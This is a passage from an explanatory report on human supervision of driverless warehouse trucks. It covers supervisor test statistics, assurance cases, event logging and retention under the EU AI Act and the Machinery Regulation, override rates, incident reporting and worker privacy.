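Having 15 supervisors press the button four times each is cheaper than having 60 supervisors press it once each, but it is less informative because someone who misunderstands the console once will probably do so again.

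The same problem affects the full-shift test, where the maker expects some misses and wants to estimate how many. Suppose supervisors stopped the truck in time for 60 of the 144 hidden faults, or 42%. If results from one person have an assumed correlation of 0.2, the usual correction is:

effective number of results = 144 ÷ (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2) = 72

With 72 independent results, the detection rate could plausibly be as low as 32%. The maker should use that figure in its risk assessment, because the most serious error would be to overestimate how many faults supervisors detect. Testing more people would reduce the uncertainty faster than giving each person more faults, and adding faults would also make the shift less realistic.

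All these calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of future supervisors. A maker that tests 299 of its own employees gets a precise estimate of how well those employees oversee the system, but future supervisors may perform differently.

### Joining the tests to the engineering evidence

The full-shift test covers only one part of the truck's safety, and an assurance case connects it to the rest. Like the safety case in the planned UN rules for driverless vehicles, an assurance case breaks a claim about a product into smaller claims and links each to its evidence.

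For the truck, the main claim might be that the risk is acceptable when one supervisor oversees up to six trucks.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The truck handles sudden hazards by itself | Detector tests, measured stopping distances, reliability of the independent monitor |
| A stop command works when someone gives it | Failure rates from button to brakes, measured delays |
| Supervisors prevent enough of the slow hazards | The full-shift test |
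| Losing the link is safe | Watchdog tests, forced link loss |
| Yards can reproduce the test conditions | Instructions, training material, a limit of six trucks |

Laying out the argument this way shows that the supervisor is the weakest part. The supervisor in the example misses more than half of the slow faults, while a stop circuit at performance level d has, on average, less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Upgrading the circuit to level e would cost money and make almost no difference to these hazards.

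The example also fails its own pass mark, which required supervisors to prevent at least half of the slow faults. The test supports a claim of only 32%. The maker could lower the speed, add alerts or assign fewer trucks to each person. It might also give the help requests to a second employee, so that the supervisor can watch all the time. Suppose it does, and supervisors stop 101 of 144 faults in time, or 70%, in a new test with 24 other people. The cautious figure after the same correction is 61%, which passes. The case should include both tests, and the instructions must require two people in the control room.

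A well-organized argument can also make bad evidence harder to notice. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The truck maker should therefore ask someone who did not work on the case to look for reasons each claim might be false. For example, a claim about the supervisors might be false because people in a study know they are being watched and may behave differently.

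The case should also list the changes that would invalidate it. A new camera model may fail in ways supervisors have never seen, and a redesigned console may hide an alert they used to notice. After either change, the maker would need to repeat at least part of the full-shift test. If a yard adds a seventh truck, the evidence no longer covers its operation, even if every component still works as certified.

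## Device records and monitoring after sale

The truck maker tested its supervisors with six trucks each. If a yard assigns each of them seven, or a new model makes mistakes that nobody practised handling, the maker can find out only from records made during use. After an accident, an investigator also needs those records to establish whether the supervisor had a real chance to prevent it.

### What the law requires, and for how long

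*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Lawmakers specified minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. Other providers decide which events are relevant, so a truck maker could arguably comply without logging what the person supervising the truck saw.

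Providers must keep automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. The European Union's Machinery Regulation adds longer retention periods from January 2027.

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum period |
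|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs under the provider's or deployer's control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| Machinery Regulation, any machine | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |

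Other law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period.

The five-year log may not cover everything a person does to a machine. The Regulation doesn't define "intervention", but section 1.1.9 uses the word for someone interfering, legitimately or not, with a machine's software or critical hardware. On that reading, the log would include a technician changing the braking software but not a supervisor pressing stop. The five years run from the upload, so if the maker uploads new braking software in March 2027 and a technician alters its settings in February 2032, the duty to keep a record of the alteration ends a month later.

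The one-year rule covers information such as why the detector did or didn't command the brakes. Until the delegated acts add a counterpart to Article 12, machinery law would not require a maker to keep this information if the maker treats its frozen model as outside the self-evolving class.

Both machinery rules require the data "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Read literally, this could stop a maker from using the data to improve the truck, or a yard from using it to discipline a supervisor. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect Articles 12, 19 and 72 in machinery law, and those articles are partly meant for monitoring. The delegated acts will have to loosen the restriction or create a second log with a wider purpose.

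### Who must keep a log that never leaves the device

*AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes log retention as an obligation shared by the provider and the deployer, each of whom keeps the logs they control. The Act does not define control, so it may be unclear who must keep the log when a truck stores it on an internal memory card and never uploads it. A sensible test is who can read the log, copy it and prevent its deletion.

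| Where the log is | Who probably controls it |
|---|---|
| On the truck, and the yard can export it | The yard |
| On the truck, but only the maker's tools can read it | Both in part, because the yard holds the card and the maker can read it at a service visit |
| On the maker's server | The maker, and the yard too if it can download a copy |
| On an insulin pump at home | Possibly nobody |

In the last case, the pump must be able to log events, but the AI Act may not require anyone to keep the log for six months. The patient is not a deployer, and a maker that never receives the data can argue that it doesn't control the data.

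Providers could also create such gaps through their design choices. If the truck overwrites its log every two days, the yard can keep six months of records only by copying the card every other day. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs, which would be pointless if deployers had no practical way to do this. The simplest solution is to fit the truck with enough memory for all six months and give the yard an export function.

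Machinery law makes record retention a design requirement for the control system, so retention does not depend on who controls the records. It is less clear what happens when a yard scraps the truck after three months. The delegated acts need not reflect Article 26, so the yard may have no AI-specific duty to save the card first. The maker should therefore cover this in the sales contract.

### Fitting the records on a small device

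Storage is a smaller problem than it seems, because most of the useful information is not video.

| | Continuous video at 5 Mbit/s | Ten 200-byte records a second |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 54 GB | 173 MB |
| Six months | 9.9 TB | 32 GB |
| One year | 19.7 TB | 63 GB |
| Time to upload one day at 5 Mbit/s | 24 hours | Under 5 minutes |

A 200-byte record can hold the time, the truck's position and speed, the model's output, the laser scanner's distance reading, the state of the link and the software version. A 128 GB memory card could store two years of these records but less than two and a half days of video.

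These records cannot show whether a shape in the aisle was a person or a tarpaulin, so the truck also needs some video. A rolling buffer keeps only the last few minutes. When a trigger occurs, the truck saves the 30 seconds before and after it. Each clip takes up 37.5 MB, so 20 clips a day take up 750 MB. Useful triggers include any stop command, a disagreement between the model and the scanner, and a link loss of more than two seconds.

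If the model, the scanner and the supervisor all fail to detect someone, no trigger occurs and the buffer overwrites the footage. A worker who has just jumped clear can save it by pressing a "near miss" button on the truck or at the gate. Reaching the button may take several minutes, so the buffer should hold about ten minutes of video, or 375 MB.

An offline device also has to record accurately when events happen. A cheap clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million (an assumed figure) drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, in which time the truck can travel 3.5 metres. After a week the error is 12 seconds, which could make a stop command sent before a collision appear to come after it.

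The truck should number every record and use a counter that never runs backwards. When it reconnects, it should log its clock error and leave the old entries unchanged. If the clock is 12 seconds fast after seven days, an investigator can subtract about six seconds from an entry made halfway through that period. The numbered messages that reset the watchdog timer are even more useful, because investigators can use them to put events on the truck and the console in order even when the two clocks disagree.

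To make tampering visible, the truck can chain its records with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint:

fingerprint of record n = hash (fingerprint of record n − 1, record n)

Changing one old record changes every later fingerprint. Someone with full access to the truck could still recompute the chain or delete its latest records. The truck should therefore sign the fingerprints with a key in a protected chip and send the latest one to the yard and the maker whenever it has a connection. A fingerprint takes only about 32 bytes, so it can get through a link too weak for video. Once it arrives, nobody can alter the earlier records unnoticed, though a fire can still destroy them.

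The truck can delay the full upload until it is charging. It should send event records before clips, and free the space only after the server returns a matching fingerprint.

### The two draft logging standards

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft international standard on AI logging, uses risk as the main basis for deciding which events to log in the version that went to a vote in November 2025. The provider's documentation must justify those decisions, the accuracy of the timestamps and any limits on memory. The draft lists human oversight, ordinary operation and automated monitoring as the three sources of triggers, and gives a user override as an example of an event.

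The documentation must also specify how the system reacts when the log is full, but the provider chooses the reaction. The truck could be designed to finish its shift but not start another. An insulin pump has to keep delivering insulin, so it should overwrite its oldest routine entries.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, dates from May 2026 and is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's AI trustworthiness framework. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and relates logging to the AI Act, with clauses on retention, log protection, possible substantial modifications and events that help deployers monitor a system. Another clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log. This makes sense because a maker may not realise until the first winter, for example, that it should have logged snow on the lens.

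*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached final draft and the European text had reached public enquiry. Neither was in the Official Journal by mid-October, when the first harmonised standard under the AI Act appeared there. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the water-network controller's duties start.

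### Records that show whether a person could intervene

A log can satisfy the recording duty and still not help determine whether human oversight was possible. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. That depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the system and enough time to use it. A plain log from an automated truck records that the truck drove on, when it did so and whether its rules permitted this. The entries would be the same whether the supervisor had four seconds and a working stop button or was looking at a blank screen, so nobody can determine from the log whether the supervisor could have intervened, however well the maker protects it against tampering.

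Janssen concludes that a record needs both labels that match events to legal categories and the relation on which the finding depends, in this case the authority and the time available. These are not sufficient, because a record that has both may still be false.

The second requirement is more convincing than the first. An investigator can decide afterwards that pressing a button was an intervention under Article 14, but cannot work out when a picture reached the screen if nobody logged it. Shift rosters and coverage measurements may supply some of what the log lacks. Janssen plans to test the argument by giving one panel of experts a plain log, a second panel a log that shows how information flowed, and a third panel a log that also has the legal labels. If the first panel answered as well as the third, the argument would fail or prove trivial. The July 2026 report has no results yet.

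For the truck, the records might look like this.

| Question | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the supervisor see? | The pictures and alerts that the console displayed, not only those the truck sent |
| When? | The time the camera captured each picture and the time it appeared |
| Did the link work? | The message numbers that each side received |
| Did the stop control work? | Its last self-test, and the times of the command, its arrival and the braking |
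| Could this person use it? | Who had signed in, with what permissions, and how many trucks they had |
| What did the person do? | Every command, and which truck was on the main screen |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about authority. It says that proof of oversight should name the reviewer and show what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally, and that organisation charts do not count as proof.

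Suppose the truck hits a barrier that came into view 10 metres ahead, and the supervisor pressed stop 4.4 seconds after the camera first captured it. The cause was the supervisor's workload, but a plain log would make the supervisor look slow. With the delays assumed earlier, the picture appeared after 0.3 seconds and the supervisor had to press stop by 4.1 seconds, which left 3.8 seconds. The fuller record shows that another truck's help request filled the screen until 2.5 seconds had passed, leaving only 1.6 seconds to respond. The supervisor took 1.9 seconds, slightly less than the 2.0 seconds the maker had assumed.

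Much of this evidence comes from the console. During a link loss, the truck and the console each record only part of what happened, so the maker has to design their logs to be merged later.

### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of outputs that the overseer changes or stops, is the easiest figure to extract from these records, but it is a poor measure of oversight. In the next table, each yard has one truck that makes 1,000 driving decisions a day, and each supervisor overrides one of those decisions.

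| Yard | Wrong decisions | Caught | Missed | Needless overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive supervisor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive supervisor | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Good model, nervous supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rate is 0.1% in all three because it combines three unknowns:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overridden

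Setting a target for the intervention rate would make it a less useful measure, because a supervisor who had to reach 1% could do so by stopping trucks at random. The American robotaxi companies that refused to tell a senator how often their remote staff intervene withheld useful information about workload, but the rate would not have shown how well those staff performed.

Changes in the override rate are more informative. If overrides fall from 20 a day to two in the week after an update, either the model has improved or the supervisors have stopped looking. To find out which, the yard has to examine decisions that nobody overrode. Sampling them at random is inefficient, because 299 decisions without a miss would only rule out a miss rate above about 1%, ten times the truck's assumed error rate. Reviewers will find more misses in near-miss reports and in clips where the scanner and the model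 disagreed. Staging faults in a simulator tests the supervisors separately from the model.

### Monitoring after sale

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data must show whether the system still meets the Act's design requirements. These include human oversight under Article 14, so providers must monitor whether people can still oversee the system, as well as how accurate the model is. *Recital 155* describes monitoring as key for systems that continue to learn after sale.

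The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The European Union's Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance that includes a voluntary one. The Commission must publish this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the water controller's duties begin and 11 months before the pump's. The pump maker may build the monitoring into the system it already runs under medical device law if the level of protection is equivalent.

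A useful plan for the truck would name the figures to watch and the values that trigger action. Suppose 100 supervisors at different yards each face one staged fault in a simulator every three months, and normally 70% of them catch it. The quarterly result would usually vary by chance within about nine percentage points of that, so a fall to 55% would justify an investigation. The maker also needs to know how many trucks each supervisor oversees.

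Poor connections can bias this data. The trucks that upload least often are also the most likely to have link problems, so a maker that analyses only the data it receives will underestimate those problems. The maker should also count the trucks that haven't uploaded and collect their logs at service visits.

### Reporting a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as they establish a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets final deadlines for reporting. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to harms such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

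| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The 15 days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the log has not arrived. If a truck uploads its log once a week, almost half of that time may pass before the maker sees it. The yard should therefore be able to copy the log on site. The Act also allows an incomplete first report.

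The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes it harder for providers to avoid reporting an incident by blaming the overseer, because it treats harm as indirectly caused by the AI if a wrong image analysis leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. But the draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors" by users. A truck maker could hardly call a supervisor's failure to notice a fault unexpected, since its own test measured how often this happens. Consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

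The provider must investigate the incident without delay and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among such alterations. Leaving the truck running can also destroy evidence by overwriting a rolling buffer, so a collision should lock the relevant records and block automatic updates on that truck. The maker need not leave a dangerous model in use elsewhere, because it has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission.

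Under the AI Act, a pump maker reports only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries. For the water controller, the draft lists water contamination as a factor that can make a disruption irreversible. If it is still unclear after two days whether the disruption is irreversible, the provider should send an initial report.

The delegated acts under machinery law must reflect Article 73 but need not reflect Article 26, which obliges deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents immediately. The truck maker could therefore have to report accidents even though its customers have no matching duty to tell it about them.

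Near misses are not serious incidents under the European definition, which requires actual harm. The robotaxi that passed a school bus in Texas after a remote adviser's wrong answer hurt nobody, so a similar event would not qualify. Designers can learn a great deal from such cases, and providers have to look for them through their ordinary monitoring.

### When an update calls for new oversight tests

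A maker should sometimes test its supervisors again even when the law does not require a new conformity assessment. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a modification requires a new assessment only if it is substantial, meaning that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A routine model update from the truck's own maker would rarely qualify, even if it made faults much harder for supervisors to spot.

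The maker should ask instead whether the update changes what supervisors see, which faults they have to catch or how long they have.

| Update | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Corrects a route-planning bug, with the same display and the same kinds of error | The software only |
| Changes the wording or layout of alerts | How supervisors respond to those alerts |
| Installs a model that fails in different situations | Whether supervisors detect the new faults |
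| Raises the speed or adds a delay | The time available, then the full-shift test |
| Moves a task between the supervisor and the truck | The full-shift test, after new training |

A better model can weaken oversight, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose an update cuts a truck's errors from ten a month to five, and the share that supervisors catch falls from 70% to 30%. The number of missed errors then rises from 3 to 3.5 a month.

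Trucks with poor connections receive updates at different times, so one supervisor may be watching trucks that run different software versions and fail in different ways. The console should display each truck's version. Section 1.1.9 already requires a machine to identify its safety software and provide that information at all times in an easily accessible form, which for an offline truck means on the truck itself.

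### Privacy and worker surveillance

The records that protect supervisors from unfair blame also show when they signed in, which picture they had open and how quickly they reacted. The video includes drivers and pedestrians who had no choice about appearing in it. EU data protection law applies to all of this data.

Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If data protection law requires an impact assessment, the employer must use the provider's instructions to carry it out. The delegated acts for machinery need not include these duties, so the truck's supervisors may have to rely on data protection and national labour law alone.

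An employer could track supervisors' eyes to learn whether anyone was looking when the log shows no button press, but this has serious drawbacks. Almost everyone's attention fades during a long watch, so constant tracking would mostly record the effects of a badly designed job and make them look like individual failings. It could also distort the other records. Supervisors who expect a reprimand for each late response have a reason to press stop too often, and workers will report fewer near misses if their reports lead to discipline.

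Recording the console is better than recording the person. The log can identify each supervisor by a code, which the yard links to a name only after an accident and with the agreement of a workers' representative. The yard can measure attention in drills that staff know about, blur faces in clips kept for statistics, and delete routine clips early. The CEN-CENELEC draft supports this approach, since it requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements and to consider the different purposes of logging when they protect information.

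Workers have their own reasons to want a log, as the trade unions' forklift example shows. Drivers and supervisors will accept a log more readily if the employer agrees in writing not to use it to set pay or rank staff.
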